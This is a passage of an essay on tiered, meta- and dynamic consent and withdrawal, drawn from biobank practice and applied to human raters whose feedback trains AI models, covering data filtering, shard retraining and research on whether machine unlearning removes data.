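Critics of tiered consent say that it is slow and cumbersome. Wiertz and Boldt note that this is especially true when a complex form has to be translated into several languages. Mikkelsen and colleagues add that a menu demands more of people than a single question, because they have to assemble a set of choices that reflects what they want. Someone who misreads one item may permit a use they meant to refuse.

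The Australian project gives the critics only weak support, because most of the participants who made no choices had probably never seen the optional questions. Of the 18,212 people in the analysis, only 23.5 percent answered any of these questions, and the rest gave broad consent on another page. The link to the questions was low on the project's web dashboard and marked optional, and 91 percent of the web users who made no choices had never opened the page with the questions. A small group of 86 people enrolled through a different system, which showed them the questions during enrolment. The questions were still optional, but 87 percent of this group answered them. An AI company therefore learns very little from how few users change a setting that is hidden three menus deep.

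Another reply to the critics is that a few well-chosen questions can capture most of the preferences that a longer menu would. The Australian answers support this fairly strongly. Among those who used the menu, about 78 percent allowed universities to use their samples and data, 59 percent allowed governments and 34 percent allowed companies. Of the 1,444 people who accepted commercial use, 1,334 also accepted the other six items. One question about companies would therefore have identified everyone who had no objections, and wrongly included only 110 others. A second question, about governments, would have separated many of the rest.

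Nobody knows which questions would divide raters this well. A laboratory could find out by giving a few hundred raters a long menu of uses and keeping the three or four items on which they disagreed most. Copying the biobanks' categories would be a mistake, since a tier for "commercial use" helps little when the laboratory is a business.

Mikkelsen and colleagues also doubt that the categories are as clear as they look. Much of the research at public institutions now involves private partners, so a biobank that offers "public" and "private" tiers must either refuse every mixed project or decide where each one belongs. If the biobank decides, the donor has less control than the form appears to offer. They also worry that whoever writes the list will build in their own values, leaving people with unusual objections less protected than the majority. Wiertz and Boldt reply that the public could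 help choose the categories, and that a form could include a box for people who would rather decide project by project. That box protects people whose objections are missing from the list, but everyone who ticks it will get a lot of requests.

### Meta-consent

The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm proposed a system called meta-consent, in which people choose how they want to be asked for consent in future and can choose differently for different kinds of data or research. *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data* (Ploug and Holm, 2017) describes four options: specific consent, broad consent, blanket consent and blanket refusal. Mikkelsen and colleagues give the example of a woman who wants to decide on each study with possible military applications, but is happy to give a single broad consent to publicly funded health research.

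Ploug and Holm want to prevent people from agreeing out of habit, which tends to happen when requests arrive too often. Under meta-consent, people get individual requests only about subjects they asked to be consulted on. The system needs infrastructure to store their choices, generate the requests and send the replies to researchers. Ploug and Holm think this would be fairly easy in Denmark, where everyone has a personal identification number and an official electronic mailbox.

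A study tested a smartphone app on a sample of the Danish population in 2016. Of 1,000 people invited, 221 completed it, and the median user took less than four and a half minutes. The app also estimated how many requests users' choices would produce and how much those choices would limit research.

| Type of research | Never allow | Ask every time | Ask rarely | Always allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
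| Public | 1.4% | 29.9% | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| Private, non-commercial | 1.8% | 51.1% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| Private, commercial | 4.1% | 62.0% | 18.6% | 15.4% |

About 77 percent found the choices easy to understand, and 89 percent thought it important for citizens to have them. The test did not measure whether participants had understood the choices, and people who were comfortable with smartphones were more likely to take part. It also did not measure the burden of answering requests, because nobody had to answer the ones they had asked for.

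In *Meta-consent for the secondary use of health data*, Cumyn, Barton and colleagues (2021) explored the idea with 63 people in eight focus groups in Quebec and found them supportive. They classified research by whether the data directly identified people, whether it included genetic information, whether a private company would use it, and whether it would leave Canada. These four yes-or-no features alone make 16 categories, and with four ways of consenting to each, there are more than four billion possible sets of choices.

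Many people will not fill in such a form, so the system needs a default. Ploug and Holm propose broad consent, while one woman in Quebec suggested the opposite: "if I don't answer it's because I refuse". Her rule is better if consent means authorising something, because a person who has never opened the form has authorised nothing. A default of broad consent may still be good policy for public health research, but defending it by the value of the research would be more honest than calling it the person's choice.

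Manson (2020), in *The case against meta-consent*, finds a tension in Ploug and Holm's proposal, which offers broad consent as an option even though they hold that it tends to expire over time. If it expires, people who chose it will need to be asked again, and Manson concludes that meta-consent then becomes more like dynamic consent and arguably even more burdensome and costly.

Among users of the Danish app, 62 percent wanted a request every time their data would be used for private, commercial research, and almost everything a leading AI laboratory does is research of that kind. If raters felt the same way, meta-consent at a laboratory would amount to specific consent for most of them, with a more complicated form at the beginning.

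### When one model serves every category

A biobank can send different samples to different studies. If a donor refuses commercial research, the biobank withholds that one sample from a drug company but still sends it to a university.

Tiered consent cannot be applied to human feedback after training, because every rater's comparisons adjust the same model. The laboratory may then sell that model to a school, a bank and a defence ministry, none of which requests the comparisons themselves, so there are no requests to check against each rater's choices. The laboratory has to filter the comparisons before training, when it must already know every category of use that the model will serve.

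Suppose the invented laboratory asks its 1,000 raters about five uses: the coding agent, the persuasion research, the defence licence, a transfer to a buyer, and a release of the model for anyone to download. Suppose also that 80 percent of the raters approve each use. If a single model is to serve all five, the laboratory may train it only on comparisons from raters who accepted all five, and the number of those raters depends on how the refusals overlap.

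If each rater decides on each use independently, the share who accept everything is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.8^5 = 32.8 percent.

That leaves about 328 raters and 65,500 of the 200,000 comparisons. If the same 200 people refuse everything, the other 800 raters remain, with 160,000 comparisons. (In principle the result could be worse than either. If each rater refused exactly one use, all five would still have 80 percent support, and nobody would be left.)

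Real choices are likely to fall between independence and complete overlap, because people who object to one kind of research tend to object to others. If people in the Australian project had answered its seven main questions independently, only about 5 percent would have accepted all seven. With complete overlap, the figure would have been 33.7 percent, the share who accepted commercial use. The actual figure was 31.1 percent, about nine tenths of the way to complete overlap. A similar degree of overlap would leave the laboratory with roughly 750 raters, and it could easily bear the loss of the others. But this estimate is optimistic, because the Australian categories were more alike than military work and public release, and someone who dislikes the first may not object to the second.

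The acceptance rate of the least popular use matters more than how much the raters' choices overlap. If only a third of the raters accepted the defence licence, a model that served all five uses could be trained on data from at most 333 of them, even if everyone accepted the other four uses. The laboratory would then do better to leave the ministry out or train a separate model for it.

Separate models are feasible up to a point. The laboratory could start from one model trained without any rater's comparisons, then make a general version with feedback from everyone who accepted general uses and a defence version with feedback only from those who accepted defence. This would cost much less than training two models from scratch. But five yes-or-no tiers allow 32 different sets of answers, and no laboratory will maintain 32 versions. The laboratory would also have to avoid training the defence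 version on the general version's answers. Developers often train one model on another's output, and here that would let feedback from raters who had refused defence uses influence the defence version.

Filtering also changes whose judgements shape the model. Pereira and colleagues report that in the McGuire trial, people who were Hispanic, unmarried or more educated were less likely to choose public release, as were parents deciding for a child. A defence version trained only by people comfortable with defence work might handle a question about civilian casualties differently from one that pacifists helped train. The pacifists may regret this too, although they chose not to take part.

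### Tiers a laboratory can enforce

A tier is worth offering only if the laboratory can tell whether it has complied with it. Several tiers meet this condition, although none of them covers everything.

| What the rater can choose | How the laboratory complies | What the choice leaves uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| No public release of my comparisons | It keeps the files on its own systems | A public release of a model trained on them |
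| No transfer to other companies | It shares no copies and writes the limit into contracts | A buyer that takes over the whole laboratory |
| Reward model only | It fits a reward model to the comparisons but never trains the main model directly on their text | The reward model's effect on the main model |
| Deletion after a set time | It erases the comparisons on schedule | Models it trained before then |
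| No licence to named customers | It refuses the sale, or leaves the rater's comparisons out of that customer's model | Customers who get access through a reseller |

The "reward model only" tier probably needs the most explanation. It would suit a user who doesn't mind improving a chatbot but has typed something private, since the main model would not learn to reproduce their words. But it would not address a pacifist's objections, because a reward model can help train a military system as easily as a tutoring one. The form would have to explain this limit, or people would choose the tier expecting protection it does not give.

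These tiers all concern what the laboratory does with a file or a contract. It has much less control over what a model learns to do. For example, a laboratory can refuse to run a persuasion project, but it can't promise that a chat assistant trained to write answers people prefer will be unpersuasive.

Mikkelsen and colleagues describe a similar problem in medicine. A woman allows cancer research on the assumption that it will not involve cloning human tissue. Years later cloning becomes an important technique in cancer research, and the biobank uses her samples for it. The biobank has followed her answer exactly, but it recorded only that she ticked "cancer", not why she agreed. In the same way, a rater may tick "coding assistants" while assuming that a coding assistant could not break into a hospital's computers. If the laboratory discovers in testing that its new agent can, it will still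 have the rater's consent on record.

Adding a tier for "no models that can break into computers" would not solve the problem, because testing a model after training would be too late to keep the data out of it. The laboratory would have to exclude the comparisons made by raters who chose that tier from any training run that might produce the ability, which for a frontier model could mean every run.

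The laboratory could instead offer a tier that limits what it does after testing a model: "If your tests find that a model can break into computers, do not use my comparisons to train the next one." Raters who tick this box would still have contributed to the first model found to have this ability. But the laboratory can keep the promise, and an outside auditor with access to the test results and training records could check that it had.

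## Dynamic consent: asking again as uses change

Whoever writes a tiered form has to list the categories before anyone knows what the new uses will be. Dynamic consent postpones part of the decision until a new use comes up. The invented laboratory could wait to ask raters about the coding agent until it had one to describe. Several research projects have built platforms that can do this, and the software seems to work. But most people who join such a platform rarely return to it, so its designers must decide what to do when someone doesn't reply, and that decision can matter more than the replies.

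### From the login to the data

A platform has to link each set of choices to the right person. *‘CTRL’* (Haas, Teare and colleagues, 2021) describes a web application that the research network Australian Genomics built for its studies. Only people with a study number can register. *Dwarna* (Mamo, Martin and colleagues, 2019) describes the Malta Biobank's prototype, where donors log in under a pseudonymous code and the biobank keeps the link between codes and real identities on its own premises.

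The platform then stores people's preferences. CTRL's questions cover much the same topics as those in Mackenzie's Mission, the Australian screening project. The designers had planned to let people choose types of research separately for each organisation, but they dropped the idea because the resulting grid was too complicated.

When a new use comes up, the platform notifies people or lists the study for them to find. CTRL users can ask for an alert every time their data is shared. In Dwarna, each study has a page that lists its aims and the researchers involved. Donors give or withdraw consent there after passing a short quiz about their rights and what they are consenting to. Requiring the quiz is sensible when people give consent but harder to defend when they withdraw it, since nobody should have to pass a test to leave a study.

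Platforms differ in how they treat people who don't decide. In CTRL, "not sure" counts as "no". In Dwarna, donors consent to each study separately, so a donor who never logs in takes part in none. Mackenzie's Mission used an adapted version of CTRL but relied on broad consent for everyone who skipped the detailed questions.

Finally, a participant's decision has to reach whoever holds the data. CTRL sends the study team a daily report of changes and copies urgent ones directly into the study database, which keeps a full history. Dwarna records each change in a blockchain, a shared log that is very hard to alter afterwards. Neither system can take back data that researchers have already used. An AI laboratory would need to check the stored permissions whenever it assembled a training set. A later refusal would not by itself remove the data's influence from a model already trained on it.

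None of these steps requires a new consent for every study. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues point out that people can give broad consent through a dynamic platform and later use the platform for activities that were not foreseen when they consented. A platform can also offer tiers of consent. The CHRIS study in South Tyrol, Italy, combines several approaches. Its participants agree to broad areas of research under specific rules about access and sharing, and they can change some of their choices later.

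Bruns and Winkler (2024), in *Dynamic consent: a royal road to research consent?*, use the term more narrowly, to mean a model in which researchers must seek consent for each new study. They object much less to the software, which they think could support broad consent.

### How people use the platforms

CHRIS has the longest record. *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study* (Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues, 2022) describes it. The CTRL figures below come from *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023), a study of how people with inherited heart conditions and their families used CTRL.

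| Project | People who joined | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| CHRIS | 13,393 between 2011 and 2018 | 22 people changed a choice in that period |
| CTRL | 91 of 600 people in the heart study | Nobody changed a choice, and 78% of the users tracked logged in only once |
| Mackenzie's Mission | 18,212 in the analysis, of whom 4,288 set detailed preferences | 282 people changed a preference |

Other projects offer less evidence. RUDY is a British study of rare diseases of the bones, joints and blood vessels. Its Japanese counterpart enrolled 23 people in two and a half years, although it had focused on involving patients in its design. Dwarna was still a prototype in 2019.

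EXCEED, an English health study with more than 10,000 participants, considered adding a dynamic consent platform. Wallace and Miola expected participants to be enthusiastic and ran four small focus groups (*Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study*, 2021). The participants liked the idea of updating their details, and one said she probably couldn't say what she had agreed to. But they trusted the researchers, were happy with the existing arrangements and did not strongly support a platform. They all came from the study's engagement group, so they were probably more trusting than most EXCEED participants.

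The number of changes may be low because most people were content. In CHRIS, 99.7 percent had agreed to share coded data with research partners, so few had a reason to change their choice. Half of the changes came within 18 days of the original consent, which looks more like second thoughts about the form than a reaction to new research. In Mackenzie's Mission, about 61 percent of the changes on the main portal came within an hour of the person's first answer.

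Haas and colleagues report that 42 people in Mackenzie's Mission changed their preferences within a week of receiving their test results. Another 219 changes came from 43 people after the project emailed all participants to say that the portal would close and their choices would become final. These people were a tiny share of more than 18,000, but their response suggests that a deadline can prompt a decision. The closure also shows that participants can keep changing their choices only while somebody pays to run the platform.

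The CTRL evaluation includes a more direct test of notices. Of its 91 users, 58 asked to be notified whenever researchers received their data. The team had emailed 50 of them by the time of the evaluation, and none logged back in. Haas and colleagues conclude that they saw no consent fatigue, which is when repeated contact or decisions wear people out. The evidence is thin because only five people had received a second notice, and people who had stopped reading the emails wouldn't complain about them.

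A person who is happy with a use has no reason to respond to a notice about it, so ignoring a notice is different from ignoring a request. The closest figures to a response rate come from CHRIS, where 77 and 86 percent took part in two smaller studies nested within the main one. But CHRIS participants had visited a local centre and met staff who spoke their dialect, so a laboratory that reaches its raters through a vendor should expect a lower rate.

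Reviewers of this evidence have been cautious. Lay, Gasparini and colleagues (2025) undertook *A rapid review of the benefits and challenges of dynamic consent* because researchers were increasingly recommending such systems, but it was unclear whether they were worth the investment. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* (2026) describes existing platforms as confined to particular settings and mixed in their effects on engagement. A working group on brain organoids (small clusters of brain cells grown in a laboratory) considered dynamic consent but declined to recommend it widely. In *Transparency and ongoing communication with participants in brain organoid research* (2025), the group predicted that researchers would avoid cell lines whose donors could keep changing their minds.

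AI laboratories might do the same. If one vendor's raters could refuse new uses and another's could not, a laboratory would have a reason to buy from the second vendor, unless the law or its own commitments prevented it.

### Burden, access and responsibility

Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg made an early case against dynamic consent in *Broad consent versus dynamic consent in biobank research* (2013). They worried that repeated requests would tire people, and that many requests would concern studies that differed only in minor details. They added that more information does not necessarily make consent more informed. They also thought dynamic consent would leave each donor to judge the ethics of projects that a committee is better placed to assess. They preferred broad consent with competent review and active efforts to keep donors informed.

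Supporters reply that designers can control the burden. In her thesis *Dynamic Consent: a mechanism for engagement*, Schuler Scott (2022) argues that communication is the job of those who collect data, not those who provide it. CHRIS lets participants choose how the study contacts them. Such measures address the complaint about too many messages better than the complaint about too many decisions, because even a short, well-timed request takes some thought. People also ask for more contact than they use. In Mackenzie's Mission, 57.5 percent of those who answered the detailed questions wanted notice of every use, while the EXCEED participants thought contact two or three times a year would be plenty.

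The worry about minor differences between uses is much weaker for AI. A donor may see little difference between two studies of heart rhythm, but anyone can see the difference between a coding agent and a model licensed for defence use. A laboratory could limit the number of requests by asking about new kinds of use but not about routine updates to the same assistant.

Digital platforms may also exclude people who are less comfortable online. In CHRIS, older participants found the platform harder to use, so the study let people change their choices by telephone, and staff helped them with the form when they visited. The CTRL evaluation found no difference in age or education between people who registered and those who did not, but 91 users are too few to rule one out, and the researchers had no reliable data on ethnicity. Raters already work online, so their difficulty is more likely to be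 a lack of time or a notice in a language they don't read easily.

On ethical review, Mascalzoni and colleagues reply that CHRIS participants make their choices within limits set by the study's own governance. A committee can reject a bad project before any donor hears of it, and the projects it approves still need the donors' permission. This reply holds only where there is a committee. An AI laboratory without one might ask its raters for permission to use their data in persuasion research, and treat their agreement as proof that the research was acceptable. The raters could judge whether they wanted to contribute, but they would know little about the risks to the people the model might persuade.

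Bruns and Winkler question whether dynamic consent respects autonomy better than broad consent does. Supporters of dynamic consent often argue that donors who give broad consent know too little. Bruns and Winkler reply that if this were true, researchers could not accept broad consent even from people who want to give it, and dynamic consent would be an obligation for donors instead of an offer. And if the problem is a lack of information, a biobank can tell donors about every study and let them withdraw, without asking for a new decision each time.

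This is a good argument against making everyone decide about every study. It is less convincing when the original consent was narrow. The invented laboratory told its raters only about a chat assistant, so informing them of a defence licence would not give it permission for that use.

Bruns and Winkler also reject the argument that donors need more control. In their example, a donor named Melvin allows one study and refuses another. He may have clicked the wrong button, or refused because a woman led the second study. They hold that respect for autonomy does not require anyone to act on random or prejudiced choices like these.

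But researchers still lack Melvin's permission, even though his reasons for refusing are poor. If he had declined to join the biobank out of the same prejudice, nobody would think it right to take his blood anyway. Bruns and Winkler themselves let donors withdraw from broad consent at any time. Their example is more useful as a guide to which choices to offer. A platform has no duty to let people sort studies by the sex of the lead researcher, and a confirmation screen would catch most wrong clicks.

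They also argue that people with moral objections often want research as a whole to change direction, but consent gives them authority only over their own contribution. The pacifist rater will not stop a laboratory from working with armed forces by withholding 200 comparisons. But the rater may also want not to take part in that work, and refusing can achieve this even if the work goes ahead.

### What silence means for the invented laboratory

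Suppose the invented laboratory asks its 1,000 raters separately about each of the four later uses: the coding agent, the persuasion model, the defence licence and the transfer to a buyer. Each time, 60 percent of the raters respond, and 90 percent of those who respond agree. So for each use, 54 percent of all raters say yes, 6 percent say no and 40 percent don't respond.

The laboratory wants to train one model that needs permission for all four uses. If it treats silence as refusal, it can include only raters who said yes every time:

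0.54 × 0.54 × 0.54 × 0.54 = 0.54^4 = 0.085, or about 85 raters.

If it treats silence as agreement, it excludes only those who said no at least once:

0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.94^4 = 0.781, or about 781 raters.

With the same answers from raters, the laboratory would have about 17,000 comparisons under one rule and 156,000 under the other. The more permissive rule would also count about 26 people as having agreed to everything, even though they never answered a request.

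These figures are based on the assumption that a rater's answer to one request, or failure to answer, doesn't help predict their response to the next. That is unrealistic, because people who ignore one message tend to ignore others. The table shows what happens if the same 600 raters answer every time.

| Assumption | Silence means no | Silence means yes |
|---|---|---|
| Every response and refusal is independent | 85 | 781 |
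| The same 600 always respond, but refusals are independent | 394 | 794 |
| The same 600 always respond, and the same 60 always refuse | 540 | 940 |

The gap narrows when the same people keep responding, but the default still adds at least 400 raters in every row. If all 1,000 raters had answered and refusals were independent, 656 would have agreed to all four uses. Treating silence as refusal therefore leaves out many willing people, while treating it as agreement includes many who would have said no.

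The best way to reduce the default's influence is to get more raters to reply. If 90 percent responded to each request and 90 percent of those agreed, then under the independence assumption the laboratory could include about 430 raters when treating silence as refusal and 686 when treating it as agreement. It could pay raters for the few minutes a reply takes, whichever way they answer.

Some people will still not reply. The laboratory can reasonably keep relying on what they originally agreed to, but it cannot treat their silence as permission for anything new. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* (2025), an interview study, proposes "dynamic broad consent", in which patients give broad consent, hear regularly about the studies that use their data, and can withdraw from all or some of them. A patient who does nothing has still agreed to the range of research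 described on the consent form.

The laboratory's raters agreed only to help build a chat assistant, so their silence should count as refusal for all four uses, even though this could leave the laboratory with as few as 85 raters. If they had accepted the broad scope statement outlined earlier, which covers assistants that write and run software, the laboratory could tell them about the coding agent and treat silence as continued consent.

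Bruns and Winkler are sympathetic to opt-out systems for medical research, because they think it fair to expect people who object to say so when the research greatly benefits public health. A commercial laboratory has weaker grounds for expecting this of its raters, and can fairly expect it only if the notice reached them.

### Whether a predicted choice is consent

A laboratory could try to predict what each silent person would have said, rather than apply one rule to all of them. Norval and Henderson (2019) tested this idea in *Automating dynamic consent decisions for the processing of social media data*. They recruited 100 British adults who used social media for health purposes, and 67 completed the study. Each participant saw up to 100 items from their own Facebook profile and said whether it would be appropriate to share each one with researchers, clinicians, members of a medical support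 group or the general public. They made 4,660 decisions, 53 percent of them in favour of sharing.

Norval and Henderson trained several models on some of the participants and tested the one they chose on 12 others. They had set this model to rarely share something against a person's wishes. It withheld 97.0 percent of the items that people wanted withheld but identified only 32.7 percent of the items they were willing to share. Overall, it was right 65.3 percent of the time. These rates imply that people wanted to withhold about one in twelve of the items it would have shared.

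The sample was small and 87 percent female, and participants judged hypothetical sharing at a single point in time. The best predictor was how often a person had approved earlier requests, so even with a larger sample, the method would work worst for people who have never answered one, whose choices a laboratory would most like to predict.

Predicting consent can also distort the data. A simpler version of the model, which used only people's past approval rates, looked accurate because it shared everything from a few people who had approved nearly every request and nothing from anyone else. A laboratory that selected comparisons this way would train its model on the judgements of its most permissive raters.

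To consent, in Beauchamp and Faden's sense, is to authorise something. Even a perfect prediction would not be consent, because it is only evidence of what someone would authorise if asked. For example, a bank may not send a customer's money to the customer's cousin, even if it correctly predicts that the customer would lend it.

People can, however, authorise a program to decide for them. This is much like leaving later decisions to a biobank's committee, and it can be valid if people know roughly how the program decides, can see what it has decided, and can overrule it. Norval and Henderson similarly argue that nobody should predict people's consent without their prior knowledge and informed permission. Raters would have consented to a process if they had asked for this service, but not if they had merely ignored four emails.

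The safest arrangement would be for the program to refuse automatically when it predicts a refusal, and to ask the person to confirm whenever it predicts agreement. Norval and Henderson note that this would essentially prevent wrongful sharing. With the accuracy they found, people would have had to answer fewer than one request in five, but the program would have refused about two thirds of the uses they were willing to allow.

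If an AI laboratory used raters' comparisons to predict whether they would consent, instead of asking them, that would be another new use of the data. Many raters would find it more intrusive than being asked, since their choices between answers about war or policing may reveal a good deal about their values.

### Raters who are hard to reach or afraid to refuse

When a laboratory buys comparisons, the vendor holds the raters' contact details. The laboratory could send consent requests through the vendor by attaching a code to each rater's comparisons, as Dwarna does with its donors. The vendor would match the codes to email addresses and forward the messages. This would work only while the two companies cooperated, and a laboratory may drop a vendor abruptly, as Google moved to do with Scale. The contract would therefore have to require the vendor to keep forwarding requests after the work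 ends.

Raters also become hard to reach when they change email addresses, lose access to their accounts or move to another platform, and a vendor has little commercial reason to keep track of them. CTRL's designers warn that an automated system may also keep writing to someone who has died. A request that never arrived should not count as any kind of silence, so the laboratory would need to record whether each one was delivered and opened. An independent contact service, funded jointly by laboratories and vendors, would probably be a more reliable way to reach former raters than any single platform.

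AI development also moves faster than most biobank research. New models arrive within months, while CHRIS took seven years to recruit its participants. Asking about every model would exhaust raters, and waiting for late replies would delay training. The laboratory could instead ask raters twice a year about kinds of use, with replies due before it fixes the next training set. Later replies would apply to the following set.

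Secrecy limits what those requests can contain. A laboratory won't describe an unreleased product to thousands of contractors, some of whom also work for its competitors. It can usually describe the kind of use, the kind of customer and the main risks it knows about, which is enough for many decisions. If it can't say that much, it should wait to use the comparisons until it can. Vendors would also have to let raters keep copies of each request and their answer, which would mean relaxing rules like Outlier's ban on keeping records.

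Fear of losing work may be the most serious problem. A heart patient who refuses to share data with companies keeps the same doctor, but a rater who refuses a defence licence may suspect that the vendor will offer them fewer tasks. Platforms seldom explain why they offer someone less work, so the rater could never be sure whether refusing was the reason. Some raters would agree in order to protect their income. The 90 percent agreement in the invented example could then reflect the raters' need for work more than their views, and the laboratory could not tell from the replies.

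A promise not to retaliate would help only a little. It would be better if the vendor never saw the answers. An independent body could collect them and tell the laboratory which raters' comparisons it may use, identifying the raters by code instead of name. The laboratory would have to agree not to share the list with the vendor. This might not be enough for very small projects, because a manager with five raters could guess who had refused.

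Chatbot users are easier to reach because the company has their account details and can ask them the next time they log in. It can also require an answer before they continue, as Anthropic did in 2025, which gets a response from nearly everyone who still wants the service. The answers will better reflect what users want if the company preselects neither choice and lets people keep using the service either way.

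## Withdrawal after a model has been trained

A rater who agreed to every request may still change their mind a year later. If the laboratory has not yet trained on their comparisons, it can leave them out, and a dynamic consent platform can record the decision. Once the laboratory has trained a model on the comparisons, deleting them does not undo their effect on the model. Biobanks have dealt with a milder form of this problem for years, mostly by promising participants less than complete withdrawal.

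### What leaving a biobank stops

UK Biobank gives participants three ways to leave. With "no further contact", it stops writing to them but keeps using their samples and collecting information from their health records. With "no further access", it collects nothing new, but researchers can still use what it already has. It destroys the samples and information only if the participant chooses "no further use".

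Destroying the biobank's copy of a participant's data achieves little if researchers keep using theirs. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* describes how, from April 2026, the company that runs its research platform enforces withdrawals. Researchers lose access to shared files containing a withdrawn participant's data until the researchers complete an update.

Other programmes acknowledge that they cannot retrieve every copy of a person's data. Our Future Health's *How can I leave the programme?* says that full withdrawal does not remove data from research that has already started or from data sets prepared before the person left. An older fact sheet from the US All of Us Research Program warns that the programme cannot get back information that researchers already have.

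Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014), in *The evolution of withdrawal*, trace how the meaning of withdrawal has changed. The Nuremberg Code let a person end an experiment when continuing seemed impossible to them. A biobank donor has no experiment to end, and nobody can undo past uses of their data, so withdrawal has come to mean forbidding future uses. US rules can be weaker still. Under 2010 guidance from HHS, investigators may destroy the data they have already collected or keep analysing it, even if it identifies the person who left, as long as the analysis is part of the approved study. The guidance recommends that consent documents explain what withdrawal will mean.

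Trained models do not fit easily into this practice. Biobanks can reasonably treat a published study as finished, but a trained model keeps producing new results as long as somebody runs it. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers keep models trained on participants' data and share those that cannot reproduce data about individuals, but it has no rule for models trained on the data of someone who later withdraws.

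### Where a rater's influence remains

Suppose a pacifist in the invented laboratory withdraws after it has trained the coding agent. Their 200 comparisons may have left an influence in four places:

- The dataset contains the comparisons themselves. The laboratory can delete them if it recorded who made each one, although the vendor may have another copy.
- The reward model's scores reflect the rater's choices, mixed with those of 999 other people.
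- The final model learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly.
- Later models may have trained on answers that the final model wrote, without using any of the original comparisons.

Developers have to treat the reward model and the final model differently. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain that they could not remove comparisons directly from the final model, because a comparison contains two answers to a prompt and the final model produces only one. They first changed the reward model to make the unwanted choices less likely. They then used its new scores to tune the final model on the prompts it had answered badly, while keeping its behaviour on other prompts close to what it had been.

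The method was designed to produce better answers and would suit a withdrawal poorly. It keeps the model close to its old behaviour, which preserves whatever the departing rater contributed to that behaviour. It also makes a choice less likely, which is different from removing that choice's influence. Suppose the reward model gives answer A a 57 percent chance of winning, but would have given it 55 percent without the pacifist's comparisons. Removing them should return the figure to 55. If the laboratory pushes it down to 40, the model would be biased against the pacifist's view, and the pacifist would have been better off not taking part.

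### Five ways to respond

The simplest response is to delete the comparisons before the next training run. Like most biobank withdrawal, this protects the future only.

Full retraining goes further, because the laboratory builds a new model without the comparisons and retires the old one. Retraining a frontier model this way would usually be far too expensive, but feedback normally enters training later than web text, so removing it may not require starting over. Gray and Smith (2025), in *Technologist Roundtable*, report a suggestion that developers save a copy of the model just before adding data they may later have to remove. The laboratory could return to that copy and repeat only the later stages and the safety tests. This fails if the saved copy was trained on answers from an earlier model that the same raters' feedback had shaped.

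A developer can also plan for withdrawals by dividing the training data into shards. *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report by Shrishak commissioned by the European Data Protection Board, describes the best-known version, called SISA. The developer puts each record in only one shard, trains on each shard separately and combines the results. When someone asks for deletion, the developer retrains only on the shard that held their data.

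Approximate unlearning reduces the data's influence by adjusting the existing model instead of retraining. An output filter blocks certain answers before users see them but does not change the model.

| Response | What it removes | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion before the next run | The comparisons, from later training data | Compare the list of people who left with the files used in each new run |
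| Full retraining | Their direct influence on the new model | The same, and confirm that the old model is out of use |
| Retraining in shards | Their direct influence on the model built from the shards | The same, and confirm which shard held each person's data |
| Approximate unlearning | An uncertain part of their influence | Try to recover the data, or compare the model with a retrained one |
| Output filter | Nothing from the model | Try to get the blocked answers past it |

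An auditor would learn little about a single rater's data by comparing a model with a retrained one. Shrishak notes that because training involves randomness, the same method and data can produce different models. Removing one rater in 1,000 would probably change the model less than an ordinary rerun would. Shrishak adds that models trained on non-overlapping data can have similar parameters. An auditor would therefore have to check the laboratory's records, and a laboratory that never recorded whose comparisons it used in each training run could not prove that it had removed anything.

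According to the experts Gray and Smith brought together, developers in July 2025 did not routinely use retraining or approximate unlearning to remove data, and most relied on filters instead.

### Ten withdrawals a month

Suppose 1 percent of the laboratory's 1,000 raters withdraw in a month, which is ten people. The laboratory has divided the raters at random into 20 shards of 50, trained a small reward model on each shard, and averages the 20 scores. The chance that a given shard contains none of the ten is about 0.95^10, or 60 percent. The number of shards to retrain is therefore about

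20 × (1 − 0.95^10) = 20 × 0.40 = 8.

The laboratory has to redo about 40 percent of the work, provided it kept each rater's comparisons together. If it had scattered the 200,000 comparisons at random, each rater would have some in nearly every shard, and one withdrawal would mean retraining nearly all of them.

Waiting saves less than one might expect. After three months, 30 people have left and about 16 shards need retraining. After a year, 120 have left and all 20 almost certainly need it. Smaller shards would help. With 100 shards of ten raters each, one month's withdrawals would affect fewer than 10 percent of the shards. But each small reward model would be trained on only 2,000 comparisons and might score answers poorly.

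Shrishak suggests putting the data that people are most likely to ask to have deleted in the same shard. For raters this could backfire, because people who leave over a defence licence may share other views, and the laboratory would lose all their judgements at once.

Retraining the eight shards repairs only the reward model. It doesn't change the coding agent that the laboratory trained with the old scores, or any later model that learned from the agent's answers. Fitting a reward model to 200,000 comparisons is a fairly small job for a company that trains frontier models, so it could probably skip the shards and refit the whole model every month. Retraining the agent is the expensive step, and sharding the reward model doesn't make that cheaper.

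### Whether unlearning removes anything

Recent tests of approximate unlearning are mostly discouraging. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They trained a model to memorise these details, then applied five unlearning methods to some of them. After one method, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But the method had pushed the correct answers to the bottom of the model's probabilities. By looking at those probabilities and picking the least likely letter or digit at each step, Hu and colleagues recovered up to 97 percent of the postcodes.

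*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that changes near a model's output can hide almost all trace of a fact while the earlier layers still encode it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) places most methods that adjust a model by further training at its lowest level of forgetting, where the model stops giving the answer under ordinary questioning. It describes complete forgetting in large models as an open challenge.

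Newer methods do better. *Cascade* (2026) had the lowest scores for verbatim recall and extraction among the practical methods it compared, though its recall score of 0.266 was still well above zero. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026), which studied models that handle both images and text, tested for the weakness that Hu and colleagues had exploited. The best rule of the form "always pick the option ranked third" was right 30 percent of the time, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Four other attacks also failed. This is the strongest result of the group, but the method may still fail against future attacks.

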